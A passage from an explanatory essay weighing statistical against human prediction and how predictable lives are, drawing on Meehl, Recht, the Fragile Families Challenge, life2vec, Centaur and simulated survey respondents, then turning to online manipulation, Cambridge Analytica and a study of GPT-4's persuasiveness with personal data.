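Recht uses an argument from decision theory to make this general. Take everyone with the same recorded traits. Let q be the share of them who succeed, let p be the forecast that all of them receive, and let S(p, y) be the score for forecasting p when the outcome is y, with 1 for success and 0 for failure. The group's average score is

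q × S(p, 1) + (1 − q) × S(p, 0).

Once somebody has chosen S, the measure of success, the best forecast for every group depends only on q, a count of past or future outcomes. Because the overall score is an average over groups, nothing else about any individual can affect which forecast is best. Recht calls this "metrical determinism", because choosing how to measure success also determines the best way to decide.

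The same formula shows how noise increases error. Suppose the judge gives percentages, and researchers score her by the squared difference between forecast and outcome, so lower scores are better. A rule that always forecasts 70% has an average error of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If the judge forecasts 50% on her cautious days and 90% on her confident ones, her forecasts also average 70%. But her average error is 0.25 on both kinds of day, which is higher than the rule's even though she isn't biased in either direction.

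Recht says that statistical rules are more accurate "almost by definition". The "almost" is needed because a real rule has to estimate q from past cases, which may be too few or out of date. The argument also assumes that both sides have the same information, but in most of the studies that Grove and colleagues pooled, the professionals had more. They could have been more accurate than the rules if they had used the extra information well. They rarely were, which is an empirical finding about people and doesn't follow from the definition.

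### The professor's broken leg

Professionals often reply that they notice facts that a statistical rule leaves out. Meehl took this seriously and supplied the standard example. An actuarial table gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema on a Friday night, but this week he has broken his leg. Anyone who knows this should ignore the table, which omits broken legs because they are too rare for its makers to have thought of them. Each such fact is rare, but there are many of them, so together they could affect a sizeable share of cases.

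Meehl answered that somebody can check how often professionals are right when they make exceptions. Grove and Meehl argue that the existing studies already provide a rough check. Suppose an official and a rule each predict whether 1,000 prisoners will break parole. The rule is correct for 700 of them and the official for 650, and they disagree in 200 cases. They make the same prediction in the other 800, so the rule's lead of 50 must come from the disagreements. The rule must have been right in 125 of those and the official in 75.

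This doesn't prove that overriding the rule for a special reason is a mistake. As Grove and Meehl admit, many disagreements may just be noise. Perhaps the official had noticed something unusual in 40 of the 200 cases and was right in 30 of them. In the other 160, he had weighed the ordinary facts inconsistently and was right in 45. If he had followed the rule except in those 40 cases, he and the rule together would have got 720 right, more than either alone. Grove and Meehl knew of no study that separated the two kinds of disagreement, and they called for one.

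If research showed that exceptions made for a special reason improve predictions, they would advise professionals to make an occasional clear-cut exception, but to set a high threshold for it. A broken leg is a good reason to override a prediction that someone will go out for the evening, because anyone can verify the injury and everyone knows it makes going out unlikely. A parole officer's feeling that a prisoner has "really changed" meets neither condition. A signed job offer can be verified, and past cases may show how much difference it makes.

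Statistical rules can now use some facts that once only a human could take into account. Recht notes that language models can process detailed health records, and that the range of what counts as machine-readable keeps growing. A program can find the words "fractured femur" in a doctor's note as easily as a colleague can. Only a human can use facts that nobody has written down, and making more of those facts available to the rule means keeping more records about people.

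### What critics have to give up

This evidence most directly undermines the claim that knowing someone as an individual generally leads to a better forecast. The counsellors had far more information about their students than the formula used, but their forecasts were no more accurate. Crawford is right that prediction requires simplification, but a simplified method can be better than a person who weighs many facts inconsistently.

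In 1942 the psychologist Gordon Allport attacked the idea of applying group rates to individuals. He argued that if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it doesn't follow that a particular delinquent from such a home has an 80% chance of reoffending, because the causes in his own life will determine whether he does. The epidemiologist Austin Bradford Hill answered a similar argument in medicine by pointing out that if every patient is unique in the relevant sense, a doctor can learn nothing from previous patients, whether through statistics or ordinary clinical experience.

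Grove and Meehl give another example. A dictator makes a prisoner play Russian roulette and lets him choose between a revolver with one bullet in six chambers and a revolver with five. The prisoner is unique and will play only once, but he would be foolish to ignore the odds. Grove and Meehl are right, but the example shows only that group rates can guide a choice. The prisoner uses the odds for his own benefit, whereas someone else applies them to a borrower who is refused a loan or a defendant who is jailed. Better forecasts don't settle whether that is fair, which is the question Jorgensen and Eidelson try to answer.

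Other parts of the critique largely do not depend on whether the predictions are accurate. Rouvroy explicitly sets accuracy aside. Crawford claims that institutions choose what to optimise for their own benefit, which is, if anything, easier to believe when the optimisation works. Weizenbaum had already granted that a computer might reach correct decisions for reasons no human should accept.

Defenders sometimes claim more than the studies support. When clinicians say they want to change behaviour, not just predict it, Grove and Meehl reply that anyone who chooses a treatment is predicting that it will help. That is true, but a rule that is good at predicting who will relapse without treatment may be poor at predicting who will benefit from it. Many of the studies tested only the first kind of prediction.

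### Recht's objection and his reviewers

Recht, a machine-learning researcher, accepts Meehl's result but rejects the conclusion that rules should replace human judgement. Meehl's book ends with the warning that "always the actuary will have the final word". Recht replies that this is true only after somebody has turned the problem into one that an actuary can score. A family doctor or a trial judge may consider benefits that no score includes, and the people affected care more about what happens to them than about the average.

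He also lists practical problems. Rules go out of date, and while technology companies retrain theirs constantly, hospitals may use the same risk assessment for decades. Professionals who keep deferring to an app can lose their expertise, or become tired and careless. On outdated rules, Grove and Meehl answered that a changing world also misleads clinicians, whose habits come from old training and old cases. They are right that critics should hold clinicians and formulas to the same standard. But a clinician can take account of a change in probation law as soon as they hear of it, whereas a formula stays the same until someone updates it.

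*The Irrational Decision*, Recht's 2026 book, extends the argument to optimisation, game theory and clinical trials. Its central claim is that if people can state exactly what would count as outperforming a machine, engineers can build a machine that meets that standard. Human judgement therefore keeps its advantage only where nobody can specify success, and in those cases nobody can prove the advantage. Bultheel (2026), reviewing the book for the Mathematical Association of America, reports that it also contrasts Kahneman's school, which favours checklists because people make predictable errors, with Gary Klein's, which studies how people decide in practice.

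The reviewers mostly agree with Recht but disagree about how much follows from the limits he describes. *AI has limits, even if many AI people can't see them*, by a friend of his, accepts that machine learning has a "sweet spot" between problems that are too simple to need it and problems that are too messy for it. It adds that nobody can say in advance where the sweet spot lies, and that engineers keep enlarging it, as they have with self-driving cars. This makes Recht's argument hard to turn into policy, because a regulator can't ban prediction wherever success is impossible to specify if the only way to find out is to try. The reviewer thinks politics will stay outside the sweet spot, because people who disagree about whether to fund a playground or a fire station have no common score to maximise.

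Dan Davies is more sympathetic to changing the problem to suit the tool. In *everything is a nail, or at least it ought to be*, he argues that someone who has just invented the hammer is sensible to look for things to hammer, and even to redesign furniture to use nails. Chip designers did this with great success. But Davies agrees with Recht that once an institution has fixed a measure of success, the evidence will always favour the algorithm. The important decisions come earlier, when someone chooses what to measure, often for convenience, and can tilt the result without anyone noticing.

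The machine-learning researcher Kyunghyun Cho describes the book's effect more personally in *The Irrational Decision by Recht [2026]*. Cho had thyroid cancer in his mid-thirties, which is rare, and complains that people assume a decision that is rational for a population is also rational for each of its members. He ends by quoting the book, "Machines can make decisions. Only people can choose." Weizenbaum drew the same distinction between deciding and choosing fifty years earlier.

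The best reply to Recht, which none of these reviewers gives, is that scoring by averages is less arbitrary than he makes it sound. Someone who may one day stand before a bail judge doesn't know whether his case will be typical or exceptional. If he cares only about avoiding a mistaken decision, he has good reason to prefer the method that makes fewer mistakes overall. The score can also weight mistakes differently, for example by treating wrongly jailing someone as worse than wrongly releasing him. Recht's objection is strongest where people want something besides a correct forecast, such as mercy or a punishment that fits what they did. These aren't predictions, so a better score can't provide them.

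### The harm in refusing a better forecast

Grove and Meehl think that rejecting the more accurate method is often wrong in itself. Where people's freedom and careers are at stake, they write, using the less efficient procedure is "not only unscientific and irrational, it is unethical". They use Kant to turn the charge of dehumanisation against those who reject formulas. A therapist who relies on intuition because it makes the relationship feel warmer, although a formula would choose better treatment, is using the patient as a means to a pleasant feeling. A doctor can also use statistics and still be kind, for example when prescribing penicillin because trials favour it.

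If the bail study's most favourable estimate is right, about 419 of every 1,000 people whom New York's judges jailed before trial could have waited at home without any increase in missed court dates. Some of them presumably lost jobs or homes. They had no algorithm to blame and no easy way to discover that they had been safe to release, so their cases are much harder to publicise than Loomis's. Burgess had similar people in mind in the 1920s, when he hoped that a fairer and less political method would lead Illinois to grant parole more freely.

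This argument works best when the institution wants what the person wants, or at least something the public has openly agreed to. A patient and a doctor both want the patient to recover. A court with a better forecast can jail fewer people, but it can also jail the same number and use the forecast only to reduce missed court dates, which gives defendants as a group no more freedom. A lender with a more accurate model may approve careful borrowers whom a moody loan officer would have refused. It may also get better at finding customers who will barely manage to repay at a very high interest rate, and Grove and Meehl's moral argument does not support that use.

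## How far people's lives and choices can be predicted

A rule can predict more accurately than every professional it is compared with and still be wrong about many people, so how predictable people are is a separate question. Critics of prediction give opposite answers to it. Zuboff fears that companies can already forecast what people will do, while Abeba Birhane, a cognitive scientist who has also audited the datasets behind AI systems, argues that such precise forecasts are impossible in principle.

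People disagree partly because they use the word "prediction" for very different tasks. An insurer predicts an average when it estimates how many of its 100,000 customers will die this year, and it can get the number almost exactly right without knowing which customers will die. A shop predicts a next choice when it estimates whether a customer will click on an offer. A welfare office that reads a nine-year-old's file and asks how he will be doing at fifteen is trying to predict the course of a life, which is usually much harder.

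### Birhane's argument that people are never finished

Birhane (2022), in *Automating Ambiguity*, draws on complexity science and on a branch of cognitive science that studies thinking as something people do with their bodies, their surroundings and one another. Her argument runs roughly like this:

1. What people do depends on constant exchanges with other people and their surroundings, and these exchanges have no natural boundary.
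2. A model needs a boundary, so whoever builds it has to leave things out.
3. In such a system causes and effects aren't proportionate, so the builder can never be sure that what was left out doesn't matter.
4. So nobody can predict precisely what a particular person will do, however much data and computing power they have.

Birhane draws partly on the philosopher Paul Cilliers, who held that complexity can't be compressed, so any simpler model of a complex system must leave out part of that system. She adds that people are always changing. A conversation can shift in mood or purpose without either speaker intending it, so even a complete record of both speakers wouldn't be enough to predict how it will end.

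The same four steps apply to the weather. Forecasters leave out most of what is happening in the atmosphere and can't say whether it will rain on a particular garden in two months, but their forecasts for tomorrow are good. Birhane's conclusion depends on the word "precisely". She accepts that habits and conventions make a person's "general dynamics" predictable under certain conditions and for a certain time, and she calls any such forecast "at best a statistical probability", which is all the lender's 20% is meant to be. Her argument is a good answer to anyone who claims to predict people with certainty, but only evidence can show how accurate the probabilities can become.

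Her moral argument doesn't depend on the fourth step. Predictive systems are trained on the past and assess people by what others like them did, so they leave little room for anyone to be different. They also treat unexpected behaviour as an error, although creative work depends on it. A bank clerk who resigns at forty to write music may look to a lender like anyone else who has left a steady job.

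### The Fragile Families Challenge

Birhane cites as evidence a large test of how well researchers could predict children's and parents' lives. In *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020), Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues used a study that had followed families in large American cities since a child's birth around 2000. They gave researchers 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families, covering the child's life from birth to age nine. The researchers also saw how half of the families were doing when the child was fifteen, and had to predict six outcomes for the rest. In 2017, 160 teams submitted valid predictions.

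Salganik and colleagues scored the predictions with a version of R², which compares a model's squared errors with those from giving every family the average:

R² = 1 − (sum of the model's squared errors) / (sum of squared errors when guessing the average).

A score of 0 means the model does no better than predicting the average, and 1 means its predictions are perfect. The best scores were about 0.2 for the child's school grades and the household's material hardship. They were about 0.05 for the other four outcomes: the child's grit, eviction, whether the main caregiver lost a job, and whether the caregiver took part in job training.

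Even an R² of 0.2 is a small improvement over guessing the mean for everyone. Because R² uses squared errors, the typical error falls only to √0.8, or about 89%, of the error from guessing the mean. If that guess typically missed a child's grade average by 0.70 points, the best model would miss it by about 0.63.

The organisers also built a simple baseline from four variables: the mother's race or ethnicity, marital status and education at the child's birth, and the outcome itself, or something close to it, at age nine. It was only slightly worse than the best submissions and beat many others. The teams used very different methods, but even the two submissions that differed most had predictions closer to each other than the best submission's were to the actual outcomes. The submissions tended to fail on the same families, such as those with a child whose grades were unusually high or low.

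A forecast with an R² of only 0.05 can still be good enough for some uses, though far too poor for others. Suppose that 60 of 1,000 families will be evicted, and that a model flags 100 families, of whom 22 will be evicted, leaving 38 among the other 900. The flagged families are then about five times as likely as the others to lose their homes. A council could sensibly send a housing adviser to all 100, but a landlord who refused to let to them would turn away 78 families who wouldn't have been evicted.

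### Why the predictions failed

Several of the same researchers then went back to find out where the errors came from. Lundberg and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, interviewed 40 of the families in depth and combined what they heard with a standard way of dividing up a model's error. For people with recorded traits x, if Y is the outcome and f(x) is the forecast,

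expected squared error = Var(Y | x) + (E[Y | x] − f(x))².

One part of prediction error is irreducible error, the variation in outcomes among people whose records are identical. The other is learning error, the distance between the forecast and the true average outcome for such people. In Nautilus' *The Unpredictability of Life*, Lundberg gives the example of a parent who dies unexpectedly during a child's adolescence. No method can predict that death from a record that ends when the child is nine. Better methods or more cases can reduce learning error. The data had almost 13,000 variables but outcomes for only about 2,100 families to learn from, so many of the patterns will have been coincidences.

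Lundberg and colleagues conclude that unpredictability "should be expected in many life outcome prediction tasks", even with complex algorithms and large datasets. In *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, Yan and Rahal (2024) object to drawing a fixed line between reducible and irreducible error, because researchers are rapidly eliminating some errors that once looked permanent. The formula supports them in one respect, since its first term depends on what x includes, and recording one more relevant fact removes part of the error that was irreducible.

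The lender's files show how small that part may be. Judged on four recorded traits, all 1,000 past borrowers have a 20% risk, and the irreducible error is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.160. If the lender also records who is a nurse, the risk is 4% for nurses and about 21% for the others. This extra fact changed the decision on a nurse's application from a refusal to a loan, but it lowers the average error only to 0.159. So a model can have close to the best possible average score and still lack the fact that matters most to a particular applicant.

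More capable AI mainly helps reduce learning error, which comes from failing to make the best use of the available data. It can also reduce the error caused by missing information, by extracting facts from interviews and case notes that older methods couldn't use. But it can't predict a future event if the records contain no sign of it.

### What 78.8% accuracy in predicting death means

Denmark has some of the most complete records in the world. In *Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives* (2023), Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues turned Danish register entries on work, income, residence and health from 2008 to 2015 into something like short sentences, such as one recording a castle guard's monthly pay in Elsinore. They trained a model called life2vec, which uses the kind of neural network that underlies language models, on millions of life stories built from these entries,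 and used it to predict who would die in the following four years. They presented the result as a reply to the Fragile Families Challenge, arguing that accurate predictions about individuals are possible with sufficiently detailed data.

Newspapers reported that the model could predict death with 78.8% accuracy. The Social Complexity Lab (2023), the research group behind it, published an explanation because so much of the coverage was wrong. The test covered people aged 35 to 65, more than 95% of whom survived, so a program that always predicted survival would have been right more than 95% of the time. To avoid rewarding this, the researchers weighted the test so that deaths and survivals counted equally. On that test, random guessing would score 50%, and the model scored 78.8%.

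The figure means something different in the real population. Suppose 40 of every 1,000 people die within four years, and the model is right 78.8% of the time for both those who die and those who survive. It would flag about 32 of the people who die and 204 who don't, so roughly six in seven of the people it flagged would live. The flagged group would still be about 12 times as likely to die as everyone else. That would help a doctor decide whom to invite for a check-up, but being flagged would be a poor reason to give up a job. Christina Silcox, a health-policy researcher, made much the same point in Scientific American's *Can this AI Tool Predict Your Death?*. In the same article, Michael Ludkovski, who works on actuarial science, noted that actuaries give people a risk score instead of predicting whether each person will live or die.

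The new method also improved on older ones by less than the headlines suggested. In the published paper's supplement, an older type of neural network scored 77.8% on the same data, a simple statistical model 63.9% and life tables 55.5%. The often-quoted 11% advantage over earlier methods is for a different measure, the correlation between forecasts and deaths. A version of life2vec trained only on work records still scored 76.4%. People who worry about tracking should find this more troubling than the headline figure, because records kept for employment and tax can reveal a good deal about health.

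Savcisens and colleagues also looked at deaths among people whose risk the model had rated as very low. Of the five deaths they examined, two were from accidents, two from cancer and one from a heart attack. Sune Lehmann, who led the work, told Communications of the ACM, in *LLMs As 'Crystal Ball'?*, that such models "can't find stuff that's not in the data". The results show that models can sort people by risk very effectively when the records are good. They don't overturn the Fragile Families result, because the two projects studied different people and predicted different outcomes, which for life2vec did not include children's grades.

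### Predicting the next event and the next forty years

Researchers can now start from a language model that already contains a good deal of information about how lives tend to go. *LifeSentence* (Liu, Xi and colleagues, 2026) trained one on about 65,000 people from a long-running German survey, each described as a series of dated events such as finishing school, marrying or falling ill. The researchers cut each history off at a random point and had the model predict the next event.

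The model, also called LifeSentence, predicted the right type of event 61.6% of the time, and both the event and the person's age 35.3% of the time. The best conventional method scored 58.2% and 15.0%, so most of the gain was in predicting when something would happen. Many next events are also easy to guess. For example, military service that has begun will almost certainly end. Accuracy was lower for people in their twenties, when the most events happen. When death was the next event, the model predicted it 29.8% of the time, compared with 10.3% for the conventional method.

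LifeSentence predicted the sequence of events in the rest of a person's recorded life, which covered an average of 23 years. Its predicted sequences needed about eight changes to match the real ones, while those from the deep-learning models it was compared with needed 20 or more. Its predictions of when a particular event would occur were off by an average of 4.2 years. That accuracy is impressive for some purposes, but it would be of little use to a couple planning a family.

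The model was much better at averages. In its invented life stories, people married, had children and died at ages that closely matched those in the real population. It also reproduced women's tendency to move into part-time work after having a child, though no one had told it to look for this. A government could use such forecasts to plan school places, even though they are often wrong about individual families.

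LifeSentence is built on a modest-sized language model, and a stronger one trained on more people might do considerably better. Its results are evidence against any claim that the failures of 2017 marked a permanent limit on prediction. They also give some support to Birhane. When the researchers inserted a single event from someone else's life into a person's history, the model identified the inserted event 93.9% of the time. It was most reliable when the event was tied to an institution like school or the army, and least reliable with marriages and divorces, which can plausibly happen to almost anyone at almost any time.

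### Language models that answer as a particular person

Predicting a person's survey answers is a much smaller task than predicting their life. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 American adults about their lives and opinions for about two hours each. They then gave each transcript to a language model and told it to answer a standard social survey as that person would.

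Early reports said that the simulations were 85% accurate. As *Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out, this figure was relative to how well people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. The latest version of the study, which uses a newer model, gives the plain percentages:

| How the answers were predicted | Share of survey answers correct |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The commonest answer for everyone | 59.3% |
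| Simulation from age, sex, race and similar facts | 60.4% |
| Simulation from the interview | 69.4% |
| Simulation from the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| Model also trained on other people's answers to the same questions | 75.2% |
| The same people two weeks later | 79.5% |

On the relative scale, giving everyone the most common answer would score 59.3/79.5, or about 75%, without using any information about the person. A more informative measure is how much of the gap between 59.3% and 79.5% a simulation closes. Simulations based on the interview close half of it, and those based on both the interview and survey answers close two-thirds. Simulations based on demographic facts close almost none, which is evidence that a person's age, race and sex are not enough to tell what he or she believes.

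People's own consistency isn't an upper limit on prediction accuracy either. If a woman answers yes to a question nine times in ten, depending on her mood, two of her answers will agree 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time, but a model that always predicts yes will be right 90% of the time. Later models could therefore exceed 79.5% even if people become no more predictable.

Interviews didn't help predict choices about real money. Participants played five games in which they could share, trust or keep cash. On a scale from 0 to 1, simulations built from interviews and surveys were wrong by an average of 0.29, while predicting the group average for everyone gave an error of 0.28. When the participants played again, their own choices differed by 0.21. The simulated players maximised their earnings more often than the real ones did. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal what people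 value without showing how they will act when money or reputation is at stake. If so, a company may learn things from a record of someone's purchases that it wouldn't learn from a two-hour interview.

The study also tested published criticisms of simulated respondents, including one by Peng and colleagues that the simulations turn individuals into stereotypes. This criticism held for simulations built only from demographic facts, which agreed with a simulation of no particular person 75% of the time and with the person they were supposed to represent only 61% of the time. When the interview and survey answers were added, the simulations agreed with the generic one 64% of the time and with the real person 73% of the time.

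These results also show the extent of statistical reductionism. The average strength of the correlation between an attitude and political ideology was 0.26 among the real participants, 0.57 in the demographic simulations and 0.38 in the richer ones. Real conservatives and liberals hold many views that don't fit the pattern, and the simulations left out a good part of this variation. A campaign that relied on simulated voters would think the electorate was more divided than it is. The simulations also exaggerated the effects of five psychology experiments, by a typical factor of 8.2 with demographic facts and 4.9 with richer information, so they can get averages wrong as well.

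### Centaur and choices in the laboratory

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024), in *Centaur*, tried to predict people's next choice directly. They took Llama 3.1 70B, an openly available language model, and trained it further on Psych-101, a collection of more than ten million choices that over 60,000 people made in 160 psychology experiments. Participants gambled, memorised lists or learned by trial and error which option paid best. The paper appeared in Nature in 2025.

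Centaur's score depended on the probability it gave to the choice a person actually made. If Centaur gives the left-hand lever a 70% chance and the participant pulls it, Centaur scores better than a model that gave it 60%. For people whose choices weren't in its training data, Centaur typically gave the actual choice a probability of roughly 64%, compared with about 57% for models that psychologists had designed for each experiment. These figures aren't percentages of correct guesses, because the experiments offered different numbers of options. Centaur, a single general model, did better than the psychologists' models in almost every experiment.

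Most of the published criticism of Centaur is about what its results prove. Binz and colleagues presented the model as a step towards a unified theory of the mind. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) replies that Centaur proposes no mechanism of thought and is heading towards a model of behaviour without cognition. It adds that such a model would probably fit any data with enough statistical regularity, including data that didn't come from humans. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) points out that the claim about the mind assumes that reproducing people's behaviour indicates some alignment with how they think.

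These are serious objections to Centaur as psychology, but they offer little comfort to someone worried about being predicted, because a prediction can be useful without explaining the behavior. A casino, for example, doesn't need to know why a customer places another bet. Birhane's more relevant complaint is that laboratory experimenters take people out of their ordinary lives and give them artificial tasks, and so decide in advance which influences count. Centaur receives a written description of the task and of the person's earlier choices, which in a simple gambling experiment may include most of what matters. Outside the laboratory, nobody has limited the influences in this way. Centaur's success shows that people make regular choices in narrow situations, and some situations outside the laboratory, such as a screen with three buttons, are also narrow. Its success is much weaker evidence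 that a model could predict whether someone will change careers.

### Against Predictive Optimization

Institutions often use forecasts of the harder kind. Birhane cites the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who divided AI's uses into perception (such as recognising a face), automating judgement (such as detecting spam) and predicting social outcomes (such as who will commit a crime). He thought progress in perception was real, but called much of what companies sold to predict social outcomes "snake oil".

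Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor, Solon Barocas and Narayanan developed this into a general case in *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023). They use the term for systems that apply machine learning to predict what will happen to individuals and make decisions about them on that basis. They examined eight in detail, including COMPAS, a tool for screening reports of child maltreatment and another for judging job applicants, and found the same seven flaws recurring:

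- An accurate forecast may not tell anyone which action would help.
- The system predicts a proxy for what people care about.
- The people it judges differ from the people in its training data.
- Social outcomes are hard to predict accurately, with or without machine learning.
- It works worse for some groups, and adjusting the algorithm doesn't remove the causes.
- Giving people a proper way to contest decisions uses up much of the time and money that the system was supposed to save.
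- People change their behaviour to get a better score.

Wang and colleagues conclude that these systems fall short of the accuracy, fairness and efficiency that developers usually promise. They want developers to have to show that a system does no harm, instead of leaving the people it is used on to prove harm.

Only the fourth flaw is directly about how predictable people are. Even if later models removed it, a tool could still predict the wrong thing, or predict the right thing without helping anyone. The list is a weaker argument for leaving decisions to people, because a loan officer also relies on proxies, meets applicants unlike any she has seen before and can be misled by how they dress. The New York bail study partly met the burden of proof on accuracy by comparing an algorithm with the judges it might assist. Wang and colleagues have good reason to ask for evidence about the decisions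 a system leads to, because an AUC alone provides none.

### If prediction became nearly perfect

Suppose a lender's score improved until 99 of every 100 applicants it refused would have defaulted. Several objections would be much weaker. The refused applicants could no longer say that four-fifths of them would have repaid. Jorgensen's warning against harming people on the basis of a fragile belief would rarely apply, since one more fact would seldom change the result. Crawford's complaint that institutions mistake a proxy for the truth would apply only if the lender was predicting the wrong outcome. Birhane could still say that nobody had captured the whole person, but the lender needs to know only whether that person would repay.

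Rouvroy's objection would still apply if predictions became perfectly accurate, since it never depended on accuracy. So would Horkheimer's, because even a perfect forecast of default doesn't establish that a bank ought to maximise profit. A judge with a perfect forecast of reoffending could still be accused of punishing someone for a crime not yet committed. People who object to such tools only because they are inaccurate risk having no argument left when the tools improve, and the evidence since 2020 suggests that some tools will.

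Critics can also argue, without contradiction, that predictions are both weak and powerful. A shop that sends out a million offers can profit from a forecast only slightly better than chance, because its gains and losses average out. But a person refused a flat because of such a forecast gets only one decision, so if it is wrong, no other decisions make up for the loss.

Some harms would grow as forecasts improved. Mühlhoff worries about AI inferring what people have chosen not to disclose, and more accurate models would infer more of it. Insurance is the clearest case, and the Social Complexity Lab insists that nobody should use life2vec for it. If 40 of 1,000 people will die within four years and nobody knows which, each of them can buy 100,000 dollars of cover for 4,000 dollars, ignoring the insurer's costs. If the insurer knew who would die, it would have to charge each of those 40 the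 full 100,000 dollars, and the other 960 would have no reason to buy.

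## Whether behavioural data lets companies steer decisions

Many critics fear that companies can use behavioural data to steer what people buy, believe and vote for. Zuboff's claim that companies sell "certainty" is the boldest version. Steering goes further than prediction, which can be profitable by itself. For example, an insurer that knew which of its customers would soon die could profit without changing what any of them did. To test whether the data helps companies steer people, researchers have to compare tailored advertisements with untailored ones. If people who see a tailored advertisement buy more than people who see none, then advertising works, but the data may have added nothing.

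### Hidden influence and hypernudges

Not all influence is objectionable. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, imagine a car dealership manager who wants her staff to work late. She persuades them if she points out that shoppers come later in summer, or offers overtime pay. She coerces them if she threatens to fire anyone who goes home. Either way, the staff know what she is doing and can take it into account. She manipulates them if she influences their decision without their noticing or understanding how, for example by threatening to fire them when she has no authority to do so.

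The same three philosophers apply this to computers in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019). On their account, a company manipulates someone online if it uses information technology to influence a decision covertly, by finding and exploiting a weakness in how that person decides. One of their examples is Uber, which sent messages such as "you're $10 away from making $330!" to drivers who tried to log off. People like to reach goals, even arbitrary ones, and Uber gains when drivers keep driving.

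The driver can see the message, so it isn't obvious what Uber has hidden. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein raised this difficulty by asking whether a government that puts gruesome pictures on cigarette packets must also explain the psychology behind them. Susser and colleagues answer that it is enough that smokers can roughly guess why the pictures are there and how they work. An experienced driver can probably also guess why the message mentions $330, so the message is a borderline case. Other philosophers think manipulation can be open, as when someone gives in to an obvious guilt trip. Susser and colleagues reply that such a person either could not resist, which is coercion, or acted for a bad reason. This preserves their definition of manipulation as hidden influence, but the person may still have a fair complaint.

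Their definition also covers influence that does people good. If friends secretly arrange for a man to see articles about the calories in alcohol, and he then drinks less, as he had wanted to, they have manipulated him. They took away part of his authorship of the decision, though he may care more about his health.

In *‘Hypernudge’* (2016), the legal scholar Karen Yeung describes how software could steer the decisions of millions of people. A nudge is a way of presenting a choice that makes one option more likely, without forbidding the others or changing their cost much. Yeung compares a speed hump with Google Maps. The hump treats every vehicle alike, so it slows ambulances too. Google Maps suggests a route, tracks what the driver does, and suggests another if the driver doesn't follow it. Yeung calls this second kind of nudge a hypernudge, because the software keeps rearranging a person's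 options in response to what that person does and to trends among all its users.

Yeung calls such techniques "extraordinarily powerful", but the article explains how they work without measuring how much they change people's decisions. Google Maps is a reassuring example because the driver chose the destination. A shopping site that rearranges its offers until a visitor buys something would be closer to what worries Yeung, and experiments are needed to find out how often that succeeds.

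### Facebook's news feed, personality advertisements and Cambridge Analytica

In the best-known early experiment, researchers at Facebook and Cornell University changed what nearly 700,000 Facebook users saw for a week in 2012 to test whether emotions spread online. They held back a share of friends' posts containing positive words from one randomly chosen group, and a share of those containing negative words from another. Then they counted the emotional words in the users' own posts. They published the results in 2014.

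Users who saw fewer positive posts used fewer positive words, by about one word in every thousand. Their use of negative words rose by less than half that much. The effect is probably real, because the researchers assigned people at random, but it is tiny, and a word in a post is a poor proxy for a mood. The experiment also didn't use anyone's profile to choose which posts to hide. People protested afterwards, Yeung writes, mostly because Facebook hadn't told users about the experiment. The secrecy was a good reason to object, even though the effect was small. Facebook first defended the experiment as a way to improve its service, then admitted that it had handled the study badly.

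In 2017 the psychologist Sandra Matz and three colleagues reported much larger effects from matching advertisements to personality. In one study they used Facebook "likes" to find women who were probably extraverted or introverted, and showed them beauty advertisements written for one type or the other. Women were about one and a half times as likely to buy when the advertisement matched their type. The campaign reached about 3.1 million people but produced only 390 purchases. If the matched and unmatched groups were equal in size, matching raised the purchase rate from roughly one in 10,000 viewers to one in 6,600.

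Even that may overstate the effect of the match. Dean Eckles and two colleagues objected in 2018 that the researchers had not randomly assigned viewers to advertisements. The researchers chose the audiences, but Facebook's software determined who within each audience saw the advertisement, and it shows advertisements more often to people who are predicted to respond. The women who saw a matched advertisement might therefore have already been more likely to buy. Matz and colleagues replied that this was very unlikely to explain their results. They may be right, but a randomised comparison would be needed to settle the question.

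The political firm Cambridge Analytica made this kind of targeting famous. Susser and colleagues recount that a contractor paid a few hundred thousand Americans a few dollars each to take a personality quiz through a Facebook app, which also collected data about their friends, perhaps 87 million people in all. Alexander Nix, the firm's chief executive, said the firm could predict "the personality of every single adult in the United States of America". Susser and colleagues did not claim that the firm had decided the 2016 election, but they thought it "seems incontrovertible" that its methods worked at some level.

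After a three-year investigation of Cambridge Analytica, the UK Information Commissioner, who enforces data protection law, reported in a letter to Parliament in October 2020 that the firm had mostly used widely available methods. Its models had some success with people whose data had been used to build them, but were probably much less accurate for anyone else. Some of its own staff doubted what it told clients. The Commissioner also found that the firm had played no part in the Brexit referendum beyond some early enquiries.

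None of this proves that the firm's messages had no effect, because nobody compared them with untargeted ones. But the scandal is much better evidence of a breach of privacy than of control over voters. Critics who treat Nix's sales talk as fact are repeating an industry's boasts. The Commissioner fined Facebook 500,000 pounds for failing to protect users' data, which was an offence whether or not the messages changed any votes.

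### What personal data adds to an AI's arguments

Tailoring helps only if people differ in how they respond to a message. Suppose one message moves young voters by four points and old voters by two, and a second does the reverse. With equal numbers of young and old voters, either message alone moves opinion by three points on average, while a campaign that knows everyone's age can move it by four. If instead the first message moves everyone by three points and the second moves everyone by two, knowing their ages adds nothing. In 2020, Alexander Coppock and two colleagues published 59 experiments on political advertisements and found small effects regardless of who the viewer was.

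Language models might change this, since they can write a new argument for every person and answer objections. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 Americans debate either another person or GPT-4 on questions such as whether pupils should wear uniforms. Some opponents received the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had this information, the odds that participants would move towards its view were 81.2% higher than when they debated a person without it, which means GPT-4 was the more persuasive opponent in 64.4% of the comparisons that weren't a tie.

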